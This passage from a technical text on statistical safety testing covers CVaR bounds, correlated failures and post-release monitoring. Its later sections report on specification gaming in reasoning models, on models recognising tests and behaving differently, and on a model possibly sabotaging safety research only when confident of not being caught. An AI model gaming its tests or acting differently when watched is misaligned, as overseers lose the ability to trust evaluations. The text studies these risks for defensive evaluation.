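Most of the bounds assume independent runs, but runs that share a faulty sensor, a software version or an unusual day are not independent. Suppose 10,000 runs come in 100 batches of 100, and the costs of any two runs in the same batch have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the sample mean is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as high as for independent runs, so the sample estimates the mean only as precisely as about 1,700 independent runs would. If all the runs in a batch always fail or succeed together, the sample is equivalent to 100 independent runs. The lowest CVaR bound that 10,000 flawless runs could support at α = δ = 0.05 would then be 0.59b, compared with 0.006b if they were independent.

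Language models have the same problem when a test reuses prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates the error due to the choice of prompts from the error due to sampling responses. Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces only the second error, so each prompt counts as one observation, as with policy entropy. For a CVaR bound by the fixed-x route, the tester should average the excess (X − x)⁺ over the responses to each prompt, because averaging the costs would hide a harmful response among harmless ones.

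After release, tail risk also depends on whether copies of a system fail together. If 1,000 copies each have a probability of 0.001 of causing damage b on a given day and fail independently, the total damage averages about 3.5b over the worst 5% of days. If a shared fault makes them all fail on the same days, that average is 20b. In both cases, the mean total damage is b per day and each copy's CVaR at the 5% level is 0.02b, so testing single copies cannot distinguish the two cases.

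Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the total damage is at most 1,000 × 0.02b = 20b, however the failures are related. An operator can plan for this worst case without knowing anything about shared faults. To show that the true figure is lower, a tester would have to treat one day of the whole fleet as a single run. Spreading test runs over many days, sites and software versions also helps, but takes longer and costs more.

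### Costs that miss the harm

A test can only limit what the cost function measures. If the cost function for an insulin policy counts only low blood sugar, a policy that gives no insulin may pass easily. Holding out data doesn't help, because the same faulty cost function scores both the candidate data and the safety data. Searching for a policy can make the problem worse by favouring policies whose harm it doesn't measure.

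In language models, this is a form of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between a model's reasoning effort and how often it gamed the specification, although the size of the effect differed substantially between models.

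CVaR amplifies errors in the cost function, just as it amplifies a shift in conditions. If the cost function misses harm of up to b in a fraction q of runs, the true CVaR can exceed the measured one by up to qb/α. Missing harm in 0.5% of runs can add 0.1b at α = 0.05. One remedy is to have people check a random sample of runs. If they find no missed harm in 736 runs, the tester can be 97.5% confident that q is below 0.5%. This uses half of δ = 0.05 and leaves the other half for the CVaR bound. The check takes expert time and only catches harm that the reviewers can recognise.

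### Policies that behave differently when tested

If a policy behaves differently under test than in use, the safety data come from the wrong distribution, and more test runs only measure the wrong behaviour more precisely. An insulin formula cannot recognise a test, although patients in a trial may count their carbohydrates more carefully than usual. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were tests. When one test transcript and one real transcript were chosen at random, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did better than its older ones.

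The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more requests and had inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such mentions had little effect on behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

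More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reproduced the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant and gave it tasks based on real use. When models compared these transcripts with real ones, the best of them identified the test only 62% of the time. Models could still recognise tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and Souly and colleagues say this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models rarely do in real use. They found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might attempt it only when confident of not being caught.

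Even if no judge could tell test transcripts from real ones with more than 62% accuracy, the cost CDFs in tests and in real use could still differ by as much as 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, which makes the worst-case CVaR bound at α = 0.05 vacuous. To keep the term this difference adds to the bound within a fifth of the cost range, the best possible accuracy would have to be at most 50.5%. The actual effect may be much smaller, since most differences between the transcripts may have nothing to do with harm.

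Developers with access to a model's internal activations can also try adjusting them so that the model behaves during tests as it does with real users. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Their result doesn't show that the method would work on a model that learned this behaviour by itself, and outside testers usually lack the necessary access.

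### Monitoring after release

Runs after release happen under the conditions in which the policy is actually used, so monitoring them can catch changes that the original test could not cover. The confidence sequences described earlier suit this task because they let the operator check after every run. Suppose the limit is 0.5% bad runs, the true rate after release is 1%, and the false-alarm probability is 5%. Even with the best stake, the betting method takes about 1,700 runs on average to raise an alarm, including about 17 bad ones. If the true rate is 5%, it takes about 55 runs, including about three bad ones.

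Problems that begin long after release take longer to detect because the bets lose wealth while the policy behaves well. The operator can restart the bets at regular intervals, but this raises the overall chance of a false alarm unless they divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

Monitoring also requires someone to score the runs, and it cannot detect harm that the cost function doesn't measure. Its main drawback is that it raises an alarm only after harm has occurred. This may be acceptable for frequent, minor harms, but not for a disaster that must never happen. For such disasters, the operator can watch for earlier signs, such as near misses or situations unlike those in the safety data, and return to the previous policy when they appear. These signs give no guarantee about the CVaR unless the operator knows how they relate to the disasters.
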